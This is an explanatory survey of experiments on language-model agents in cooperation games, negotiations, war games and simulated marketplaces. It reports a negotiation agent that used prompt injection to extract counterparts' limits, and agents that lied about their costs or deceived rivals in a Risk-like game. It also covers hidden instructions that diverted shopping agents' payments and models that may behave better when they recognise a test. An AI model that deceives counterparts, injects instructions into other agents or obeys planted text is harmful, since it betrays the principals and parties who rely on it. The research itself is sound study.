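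In another game, two players want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different events, neither gets any. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played against a program that took turns, it kept choosing its own favourite, even though it could correctly predict the program's next move from the fifth round. When the experimenters asked it to predict that move before each choice, it began to take turns too. In an experiment where 195 people played against GPT-4, the same instruction led the two sides to coordinate more often in this game and cooperate slightly more in the prisoner's dilemma.

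### Which groups kept the lake alive

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in GovSim, running each model five times in each of the three scenarios. GPT-4o did best, but its groups kept the resource from running out for the full 12 months in only 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus managed this in 47% of runs, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, the open model Qwen-110B in 20% and the original GPT-4 in 7%. Most of the others never managed it, and many used up the resource in the first month.

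When the experimenters stopped the four best models from communicating, the agents overused the resource by 22% more. When an agent instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, however, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

The best-known result concerns *universalisation*, the moral test "what if everybody did that?" Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, groups then survived four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units.

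The added sentence may have helped the agents cooperate mainly by giving them the sustainable limit, rather than by prompting moral reasoning. Without it, the agents have to work out the limit themselves, and many of them are bad at this. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch alone, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. The models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer. An experiment that gave agents the limit without mentioning "everyone" could separate the two explanations.

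### What changed with newer models

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing scenario, mostly with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo again kept fish in the lake for all 12 months, as did a newer model, DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the universalisation sentence but lasted all 12 months with it.

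Other runs mixed models, which tests cross-play. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived the year in every run, because the careful DeepSeek agents persuaded the greedy GPT-4o-mini agent to catch less after the first month. With three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, the group survived in one run in three. With two DeepSeek agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake's fish stock collapsed after a month.

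Researchers continue to build on GovSim. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses it to study self-government and cites recent experiments on elected leaders, sanctions and reputation.

The broadest test of newer models is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 matrix games against each other and against fixed strategies. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each if both players cooperated, 1 each if both defected, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defected. The share of cooperative choices in this game ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play once. The models differed much less in games that require only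 coordination or competition.

Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Google's models became more cooperative, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these figures come from only a few dozen trials, but the differences are too large to be explained by small samples. A company that upgrades its agent's model might unintentionally and greatly change how the agent treats others.

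An average cooperation rate can also hide very different strategies. Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round nine, then always defected in round ten, the last round, when nobody could punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated at first and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. People usually cooperate between 10% and 20% of the time in that round.

Descriptions of a developer's models can go out of date within a year. Payne and Alloui-Cros had models compete with classic strategies in tournaments where successful players multiplied. They described Gemini as ruthless, OpenAI's models as so trusting that hostile opponents ruined them, and Claude as the most forgiving. They had tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their descriptions are consistent with Affonso's figures for those models but not with how the models' successors behave.

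GPT-4's refusal to forgive is not typical of language models either. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested models against 240 classic strategies and found that the models were generous but did retaliate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and two Llama models were at least as cooperative as people.

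The evidence is mixed on whether models respond to the chance of another round. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that models discuss this chance in their written reasoning and play differently when it changes. But *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes another experiment in which models cooperated a lot and hardly reacted to the chance of another round.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily help a group. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish selfishness, and groups with more of them earned less. The strongest models did best in GovSim, but the incentives there are different. Even a completely selfish agent benefits if the lake survives the month, so better calculation helps everyone.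 In a one-off game where each player can pay into a pot that benefits all, an agent that calculates well finds that it earns more by paying nothing.

### The case against relying on small games

The Cooperative AI Foundation's essay *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, argues that good behaviour in such experiments is no reason to expect it in the real world. It gives several arguments for this, and the experiments provide evidence on most of them.

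One problem with these experiments is that their settings are too simple. GovSim's lake has one kind of fish, a growth rule that every agent knows, and perfect records of who caught what. Real fisheries have none of these features. But if agents ruin the lake in a more realistic game, it is hard to tell whether they were selfish or confused.

The way an experimenter describes a game also affects how models play it. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) combined four games with five social settings, such as a meeting of two chief executives or a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times per model. In the setting between friends, GPT-4 cooperated in every game, even the prisoner's dilemma. It explained its choices by citing the long-term friendship, although the game was played only once.

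The evidence for this is weaker than the citation suggests. Across all the settings, the payoffs influenced GPT-4 and Llama 2 more than the description did, and only GPT-3.5 was influenced more by the description. Akata and colleagues also changed the labels, the currency and the cover story, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in almost every version.

Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish piles up and the residents must remove it, but kept the mathematics the same. Of the 11 models that played both versions, three kept the lake alive in every run, but eight kept the house habitable. Agents often discussed taking turns in the house, as people do with chores, but never at the lake. So neither survival rate measures a general willingness to cooperate.

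A related worry is that the classic games appear in the models' training data. Models may repeat what textbooks say about the prisoner's dilemma but behave quite differently in a situation that no textbook describes. Consistent with this, Lorè and Heydari noticed that GPT-4 often mistook other games for versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that random endings and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers much less useful. They are probably right about the details of play, but their prompts used the textbook payoffs and the letters C and D, so the models almost certainly recognised the game.

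The Foundation's most important objection may be that apparent cooperation can be *strategic incompetence*. An agent that doesn't notice an opportunity to exploit others looks just like one that notices and declines. Claude's cooperation in the last round is ambiguous in this way. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not be inclined to apply backward induction. If so, a successor that reasons more strategically might start to defect, and the earlier result would have falsely reassured developers who relied on it. Incompetence can also have the opposite effect. In GovSim, agents with no wish to harm anyone can ruin a lake by miscalculating.

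Finally, a model may behave better than it otherwise would because it recognises that it is being tested, and a prisoner's dilemma is easy to recognise as a test.

### Measuring properties instead

The Foundation proposes to study the properties of agents that make cooperation succeed or fail. It groups them into five clusters, which a few examples from the bicycle market can illustrate:

- *Fundamental motivational drivers* include positional preferences, such as spite. A spiteful seller's agent might turn down $50 for the bicycle because the buyer would gain too much.
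- *Modelling itself and others* includes the ability to judge whom to trust. A buyer's agent needs it when a seller promises that the brakes work.
- *Communication and commitments* includes trustworthiness. An agent has it if it keeps a promise to sell at $50 after someone else offers $55.
- *Normative intelligence and behaviour* includes third-party sanctioning. An agent might refuse to deal with a seller that has cheated other buyers.
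- *Strategic intelligence and behaviour* includes exploitability, for instance whether a buyer's agent pays more every time a seller invents a rival offer.

The list doesn't divide properties into good and bad. Being hard to exploit helps an agent protect its principal, but could be dangerous in an agent that is also spiteful. The Foundation also distinguishes what an agent can do from what it tends to do. An agent may be able to deceive but rarely do so, and a test of its ability to deceive doesn't measure its tendency to, or vice versa.

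The programme needs studies that measure how strongly an agent has a property, such as keeping promises, and studies of how that property affects outcomes when agents interact. Researchers could test a single property in many different tasks, so the quirks of any one task description should matter less. A test of promise-keeping may also be easier to disguise than a whole staged dilemma.

So far this is a plan, with little evidence that it works better. A test for spite also needs a scenario, and a model can react to the scenario's wording or recognise that it is a test. The Foundation warns that earlier work might become obsolete if researchers overlook an important property or define it badly, and that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another.

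Defenders of small games can reply that control is the point. Akata and colleagues note that economists have long used tightly controlled games to understand people. Piatti and colleagues reran their fishing simulation with the agents forbidden to talk and found that they overfished more. Nobody could rerun the same year with a real fishing fleet. The game in the rubbish experiment was simple enough to keep everything else the same, so researchers know that the description alone changed the result. Universalisation, the Foundation's own example of a property that affects outcomes, comes from GovSim.

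The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears, because the Foundation would keep simulations as a way to test predictions. Researchers could measure how trustworthy and exploitable some agents are, predict how a group of them will manage a lake, and then run the game to check the prediction. The Foundation objects to judging an agent by its cooperation score, and the evidence supports that objection, since such scores have changed greatly with a new description or a new version of a model. Controlled comparisons can still show what caused a change in the models tested, but not how large the effect would be elsewhere.

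Affonso's experiment used 38 games, which made it possible to check whether a model that cooperates in one situation is also accommodating in another. Models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when they bargained over how to divide something, so finding out how an agent will bargain requires testing it in bargaining.

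## Negotiation experiments between language models

Researchers who study how agents bargain usually give each one a score sheet that the others can't see. Suppose a supplier's agent and a buyer's agent must settle whether delivery is fast or slow and whether the buyer pays early or late. The sheet in each agent's prompt lists the points its principal gets for every option and the lowest total the agent may accept. Like a reservation price, this minimum represents what the principal could get elsewhere if the talks failed.

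| | Supplier's points | Buyer's points |
|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery | 20 | 60 |
| Slow delivery | 30 | 10 |
| Early payment | 30 | 20 |
| Late payment | 10 | 30 |
| Minimum total | 35 | 35 |

The agents take turns writing messages and can ask questions, make offers or mislead each other. The negotiation ends when one agent formally accepts the other's offer or when they run out of messages. A program then adds up the points, so nobody has to judge which agent argued better.

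Only four deals are possible, and two of them fall below somebody's minimum:

| Deal | Supplier | Buyer | Surplus over the two minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, early | 50 | 80 | 15 + 45 = 60 |
| Fast, late | 30 | 90 | Supplier refuses |
| Slow, early | 60 | 30 | Buyer refuses |
| Slow, late | 40 | 40 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

Slow delivery with late payment is a deal, but it captures only 10 of the 60 points available, an efficiency of 17%. Both sides would do better with fast delivery and early payment. Competent agents could still miss this, because either deal looks like a fair compromise in which each side gets its way on one issue. The second deal is better because each side gets its way on the issue it values more. With fast delivery, the buyer gains 50 points and the supplier loses only 10, while with early payment, the supplier gains 20 and the buyer loses 10. The agents can find this out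 by talking, but a supplier that admits it hardly minds about delivery weakens its bargaining position.

Comparing pairs of agents by deal rate alone can therefore favor the less efficient pair. Suppose one pair reaches a deal in 90 of 100 negotiations, always on slow and late. Its efficiency is (90 × 10)/(100 × 60) = 15%. Another pair reaches a deal in 50 of 100, always on fast and early, and its efficiency is 50%.

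A high deal rate can also include deals that an agent should have refused. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The buyer's agent paid $900. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) reported in *Who Should Know What?* that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of 270 negotiations. In one, the buyer's agent agreed to pay $55 for something worth $41.40 to its principal. It had concluded in its private reasoning that it should reject the offer, and the same contradiction appeared in 11 of the 13 cases. The experimenters used software that blocked these deals. They had set all the models to low reasoning effort, so a model with more time to think might make fewer such mistakes.

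### Warmth, dominance and tricks that work on machines

In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT held a competition to find out which instructions make a good negotiating agent. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then negotiated with each other over 180,000 times, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Entrants could first practise on the sale of a used lamp, as Dylan Walsh describes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. In the tournament, agents negotiated over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The organisers measured how much value the two sides created together, how much each agent claimed, how efficiently it negotiated and what impression it made on its counterpart.

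Friendly and empathetic agents reached more deals and generally did better on the main measures. Many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, because being polite to a machine seemed pointless. Dominant agents, which pushed hard for their own interests, were especially good at claiming value when they reached a deal. But they also tended to have longer conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal.

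In the bicycle sale, an agent that bargains too hard can earn less on average because it closes fewer deals. Suppose a tough agent gets 80% of the $20 surplus when it makes a deal, but makes one only half the time. It earns 0.5 × $16 = $8 on average. A friendlier agent that gets 55% of the surplus and closes 90% of its deals earns 0.9 × $11 = $9.90. An entry called "The Art of the Deal", with instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, had roughly this problem because other agents kept walking away from it.

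An agent can be both warm and dominant. The prompt for "Therapist 2.0" told the agent to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned from listening to claim as much value as possible. The agent did well both at making deals and at claiming value. This may be partly because it asked questions and learned what the other side cared about. The two agents in the delivery example could find the better deal in the same way.

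The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results. Entrants wrote their own prompts, and those who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. A cleaner test would add a request for warmth to otherwise identical prompts. Each negotiation was also a one-off, so an agent couldn't earn or lose a reputation. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

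Two of the most successful entries used methods that human negotiators can't easily copy. One of them, the overall winner "NegoMate", had to reason in writing before each negotiation about its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it would walk away. Textbooks have long recommended this preparation, but few people would do it thoroughly hundreds of times.

The agent "Inject+Voss" used *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions for another agent inside an ordinary message. In what looked like a system instruction, it told its counterpart to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and said that the sender would not see the answers. Many agents complied, and Inject+Voss then rejected anything worse than what they had revealed. It was among the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it made on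 counterparts. That impression is only a rating generated by a language model, though it could matter if agents choose whom to deal with again.

The trick might stop working once developers train their models to ignore it, but it shows a risk that standard bargaining models leave out. Those models assume that an agent can keep its reservation price secret, whereas these agents revealed theirs when a stranger asked in the right format. A principal may also lose money just because its model is weaker. In simulated retail negotiations described by Stanford HAI, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's.

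### When agents know each other's limits

Bargaining theory suggests that agents would reach more deals if they had no secrets from each other. In an example from Erdogan and colleagues, a seller's agent on Claude Sonnet 5 had a cost of $22.40, and a buyer's agent on GPT-5.1 could pay up to $26.60. The buyer offered $25. The seller noted privately that this would bring a profit of $2.60, but replied that $25 was below its cost. The buyer believed that the cost was probably above $25 and made a last offer of $26. The seller rejected that too, so both got nothing, although any price between $22.40 and $26.60 would have benefited both.

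The experimenters tested ten recent models, mostly in self-play, and changed only how much the agents knew about each other. In one set of negotiations, a buyer and a seller took turns naming prices for a single good. A profitable price always existed. At the lowest level of disclosure, each agent knew only its own limit. At the middle level, both also knew that a profitable price existed. At the highest level, both knew both limits.

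Full disclosure helped some models agree more often. When GPT-5.1 agents had four messages, they made a deal in 93.3% of negotiations with full disclosure, compared with 70% at the middle level of disclosure. With six messages, Grok 4.7's deal rate rose from 80% to 100%.

However, the deals could become very unequal. With only two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. When both limits were known, a GPT-5.1 seller got 97.3% of the surplus on average if it made the offer and 0.4% if it received the offer. This is roughly what game theory predicts. Rejecting means getting nothing, so a selfish agent should accept even a tiny gain, and an agent that knows the other's limit can offer terms just inside it. An agent that has to guess the limit must offer somewhat more generous terms in case its guess is wrong.

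To measure agreement and balance together, Erdogan and colleagues used a score based on the product of the two sides' gains. If the seller's cost is c, the buyer's value is v and the price is p, the score is

4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)²

An equal split scores 1 and a failed negotiation scores 0. For the bicycle, with limits of $40 and $60, a price of $50 scores 4 × 10 × 10/400 = 1, while a price of $58 scores 4 × 2 × 18/400 = 0.36. With six messages, full disclosure raised this score for seven of the ten models. It lowered Grok 4.7's score from 0.71 to 0.17, even though its agents then always reached a deal.

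GPT-5.1's score fell too, from 0.77 to 0.57. With full disclosure, its agents used the last possible offer in 17 of 30 negotiations, compared with 5 of 30 at the middle level. In 13 of those 17, they demanded more than in their previous offer. An agent that can make the final offer has an incentive to do this, because the other side can only accept or reject it.

### Why full disclosure can reduce trade

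The most surprising results came from a sealed-bid double auction. Three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one unit, and they all submitted one price at the same time. A program matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest bid with the next lowest ask, and so on, stopping when a bid was lower than the ask it was matched with. Each pair before that point traded at the midpoint of their two prices.

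When agents learned everyone's exact limits, instead of only how the buyers and the sellers ranked, efficiency fell for nine of the ten models. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of the falls were large:

| Model | Efficiency with rankings | Efficiency with exact limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
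| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

This is compatible with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which shows only that perfect efficiency can't be guaranteed when the agents' limits are hidden. Trade can still be difficult when the limits are known, because the agents have to agree on how to divide the surplus.

Suppose a seller's cost is $30 and a buyer's value is $75, so there is $45 to divide. If neither knows the other's limit and both follow the equilibrium rules of double-auction theory, the seller asks for $45 and the buyer bids $58.33, so they trade. If instead each knows the other's limit and tries to get three quarters of the surplus, or $33.75, the seller asks for $63.75 and the buyer bids $41.25, so they don't trade.

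Neither agent can fix this alone without knowing what the other will do. Any price from $30 to $75 is an equilibrium if both agents name it. A stand-off with no trade is also an equilibrium, as in the theoretical auction. Here, the seller demands $75 and the buyer offers $30. The agents need some way to settle on one price, such as an equal split, but in a sealed-bid auction they can't discuss it or revise their bids.

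The models' behavior fits this explanation. Knowing the exact limits led sellers in every model to ask for more above their costs, and buyers in every model but Gemini 3.7 Flash to bid further below their values. Trades failed because the prices were incompatible. The program almost always matched the right buyers with the right sellers, since the pairs it formed could have produced over 99% of the possible gains. The losses were worst in markets where even the least profitable worthwhile trade had a wide margin, although hidden limits would normally do the least harm there. Where that margin was narrow, several models completed more trades with full disclosure.

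These figures compare exact limits with rankings, so they don't show that agents trade best when they know nothing about each other. The confidence intervals also cover only variation between the 30 markets, not variation between repeated runs of the same model in the same market. Still, the pattern also appeared outside self-play. When Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, all six combinations lost between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points of efficiency under full disclosure.

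Agents can waste surplus even when they talk and reach a deal. In another game, two agents traded goods without money. In one of the markets, agent A had two units of X and one of Y, while agent B had one unit of X and two of Y. Each unit of X was worth 45 to A and 95 to B, and each unit of Y was worth 55 to A and 5 to B. If A gives two X for two Y, the gains are

A: 2 × 55 − 2 × 45 = 20

B: 2 × 95 − 2 × 5 = 180

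or 200 in total. If A gives only one X for two Y, the gains are

A: 2 × 55 − 45 = 65

B: 95 − 2 × 5 = 85

or 150 in total. An agent that knows B's exact values can see that B still profits from these worse terms and may well accept them. With money, B could buy the remaining X from A and both would be better off, but the game didn't allow it.

Across the 90 markets of this kind, telling agents the exact values instead of a ranking lowered GPT-6 Sol's efficiency from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. Sonnet probably improved because the extra detail helped it find good trades it had been missing. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, good trades were much harder to find, and nine of the ten models did better with exact values.

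The experimenters also tried giving the information to a mediator, another copy of the same model instructed to maximise the total gain. The mediator proposed a trade that both agents could accept or reject. With exact values, it came close to the maximum total gain for all four models tested, while agents that negotiated directly did better with rankings than with exact values. A marketplace might therefore benefit from collecting its users' exact preferences without sharing them with the other side. However, the mediator in this experiment received true values, and real principals would have a reason to misreport theirs.

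### Bargaining with rivals

Negotiations become harder when there are more than two parties and some of them don't want a good deal for everyone. In 2023, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues built an early test of this. Six agents with secret scores negotiated over a building project on behalf of a company, an environmental group, a trade union and others. A deal needed the agreement of at least five agents, including two with a veto. The experimenters could tell one agent to be greedy or to sabotage the talks, which could make a deal less likely. The models they used are now very old, but later researchers have kept the idea of including a difficult agent.

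In the building project, everyone could gain from a deal. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that needed each other's help although only one could win. Their game resembles the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal to conquer two particular regions. Players see only the territories they own or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent, for instance to agree on a truce or ask for troops, but nothing enforces these agreements.

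The experimenters recruited 40 students and faculty members, who played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The experimenters then had AI agents play from the same starting positions, using six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, some much stronger than others.

| | Humans | Average AI agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
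| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

Humans won about as often as the best model and nearly twice as often as the average agent. They drove harder bargains and rarely promised to send an opponent troops. Their deal rate was lower than the agents', but the exact figure is uncertain because O'Neill and colleagues give 83.5% in their results and 73.5% in their introduction.

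The experimenters also call humans significantly less reliable partners than AI agents, which overstates their results. Humans kept 65.4% of their agreements and the average agent kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro kept significantly more of its agreements than people did. But its private reasoning showed deception in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the average agent. The experimenters couldn't calculate this rate for humans, who didn't write down their reasoning.

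To find out which behaviour helps, the researchers gave one agent new instructions and left its opponents unchanged. The agent won 22.2% of games without new instructions and 12.3% when it couldn't negotiate. A prompt to negotiate more aggressively and a prompt to seek more support from opponents each raised its win rate to 30.9%. A prompt to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%, and the share of negotiations involving deception rose from 21.1% to 83.0%.

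Each game has one winner, so the four players win 25% of games on average, however they behave. The deceptive agent gained only what the other three lost, so its success doesn't mean that agents in general would do better by lying. If all four used the deceptive prompt, the average would stay at 25%, and agreements would probably become less useful. Each principal would still have a reason to choose that prompt, because an honest agent would do worse among liars. That would be an arms race like the one in the job-market example, though O'Neill and colleagues didn't run a game in which all four agents were deceptive.

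The success of the aggressive prompt also seems to contradict the MIT competition, where ruthless agents did badly. The results may differ because opponents reacted differently. At MIT, they walked away from "The Art of the Deal". In the conquest game, the aggressive agent still closed 95.1% of its negotiations, so it got better terms and lost few deals. Toughness works against partners that nearly always agree, but it may stop working if developers teach their agents to refuse.

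### Simulated international crises

Some researchers have put agents in simulations with much higher stakes. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries and found that several of the models tended to escalate conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behaviour depended strongly on how the experimenters framed the scenario.

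Payne's own experiment was longer and used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers in a tournament of 21 games. Each model faced each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. The prompts loosely based the two powers on those of the Cold War, giving one better technology and the other stronger conventional forces. Seven scenarios provided different reasons to fight, such as a dispute over resources, fear of a first strike or a threat to the regime's survival.

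Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intended action publicly and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The two sides acted at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw these described in words, without numbers. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

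All three models were willing to use nuclear weapons. The table gives the share of games in which each reached a given level, counting both sides when a model played itself:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

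Tactical weapons are smaller and meant for military targets in the area of the fighting, whereas a strategic strike hits the enemy's homeland. The last row includes accidents as well as deliberate choices. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the program made an already extreme choice worse, and Gemini reached it once, deliberately. Each model played 14 sides, so the row represents only three events.

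None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. At most, they reduced the violence. Payne suggests that training may have made the models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation may be that a model playing to win had little reason to concede, because most games ended with one side knocking out the other and the rest went to the side that was ahead at the end. A real leader, by contrast, may prefer a humiliating peace to a war that kills millions.

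GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games against the other models. Its opponents had often learned to expect restraint. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier bluffs as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

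Payne acknowledges that he can't attribute the change entirely to the deadline, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would show how much the deadline mattered. Whatever the cause, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended scenarios would have been badly misled about its restraint.

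### Objections to reading the results as forecasts

The crisis games are weak evidence of how likely an AI system would be to start a nuclear war. No government has put a language model in sole command of its weapons, and a model that advises a president has a different job from one that plays the president. Payne points out that the models used nuclear weapons at very high rates by historical standards, but people also take risks in a war game that they wouldn't take in a real crisis. The fair comparison is with people playing the same game, and Payne had no human players. Lamparth's team did compare models with people, although with older models and a different scenario.

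A model may also be acting out a story. Fiction about nuclear crises rarely ends in an early, quiet compromise, and a prompt that casts the model as an embattled leader may lead it to continue the story in the usual way. The same may be true of deception in the conquest game. O'Neill and colleagues worry that a harmless-looking game was enough to draw out lies and betrayals that models would refuse to produce if asked directly. But the rules allowed lying, and people who bluff at poker don't necessarily cheat their customers. To know whether the models would also lie in a real sale, researchers would have to test them in one, or at least in a setting the models don't recognise as a game.

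Prompts also make it harder to forecast agents' behavior from these experiments. Changing one instruction raised an agent's win rate in the conquest game by nearly half, and the MIT entrants used prompts alone to create agents that ranged from bullies to therapists. Such results describe a model together with its instructions, so a forecast would also have to predict what instructions principals will write. Principals may well copy whatever wins, but a strategy that wins a tournament has only been tested against the opponents who entered, and it can fail once others adapt to it.

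These objections matter less for some uses of the experiments than for others. If a company wants to know whether its purchasing agent can be tricked into revealing its limit, a staged negotiation in which it does so is enough evidence of a problem, and it matters little that the chair was imaginary. The auction experiment likewise gives a marketplace good reason to test its disclosure rules before adopting them, even if the exact loss in efficiency would differ with real traders.

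Most staged negotiations also leave out alternative trading partners, which almost every real trader has. The buyer in the delivery example has a fixed minimum of 35 points, whatever the supplier does. In a market, that minimum would depend on what other suppliers were offering at the time, and a buyer's agent that met a bully could switch to another supplier.

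## Simulated markets with many agents

In a market simulation, agents search among many possible partners, choose whom to contact and compare offers, while rivals compete for the same business. Competition and the choice of partners change what each side can ask for. For example, a buyer who would pay $60 for a bicycle won't pay $58 if another seller wants $45. Over many rounds, sellers can also gain or lose a reputation, and every agent can react to what the others did earlier.

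Few simulations include all of this at once. Some have buyers choose among hundreds of sellers whose prices never change, while others have sellers set new prices every day but use simple programs as the buyers.

### From search to payment

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a Microsoft simulation in which each customer and business has its own agent. One invented customer, Alice, wants a plate of crispy flautas for about $11 at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

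Alice's agent writes a search query, and the marketplace returns the names and short descriptions of ten restaurants, with more on the next page. The agent picks some of them and asks whether they have live music. Each restaurant's agent looks up the restaurant's menu and facilities, replies, and can send a formal proposal that lists dishes and prices. Alice's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it, which completes the purchase.

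An order that meets all of a customer's requirements is worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other order is worth nothing. If flautas cost $11 on average, Alice values the right meal at $22. She gains $12 if her agent pays $10 at a suitable restaurant, but loses $10 if it pays the same at one without live music. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The experimenters set up one market with restaurants and another with building contractors, and ran each experiment five times.

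Even when they had to search for themselves, the leading models achieved more welfare than a program that always chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored the other requirements. When the experimenters gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. The agents were therefore good at asking questions and paying, but lost more of the value while searching.

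When the number of search results rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was set to minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many appeared in the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business in its results, but this didn't improve its choices.

Agents also chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses might then compete on speed instead of quality or price. The worry is reasonable, but the test may exaggerate the harm. The experimenters used identical businesses to find out whether position in the search results mattered. If the proposals were also equally good, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. Taking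 the first proposal does hurt an agent when a better one arrives later, which may partly explain why long lists of results reduced welfare.

In another test, some businesses put false claims in their descriptions. A restaurant might invent a Michelin listing, or include a fake emergency notice saying its rivals had closed because of food poisoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tricks, and GPT-4.1 resisted most of them. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and instructions hidden in a description often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

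Agents in this market learned nothing from earlier purchases. A restaurant that lied to Alice's agent didn't get a bad review, and it couldn't cut its prices after losing a customer.

### Price wars and fake sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) lets sellers change their prices. Five agents run firms that sell the same product for a simulated year. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 per unit, $2 a day in overheads, and a tax on its cash. Every day, the agents set their prices and order stock, and then about 30 customers arrive. The customers are simple programs that compare a few randomly chosen firms and buy from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of money closes permanently.

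If each customer buys one unit and the firms share the customers equally, each firm sells six units a day. To cover its overheads, it must earn $2 more than the units cost, so it needs a price of at least 1 + 2/6 = $1.33, even without the tax. A single firm serving all 30 customers would need only 1 + 2/30 = $1.07. A price can therefore be high enough for one firm to survive but too low for all five.

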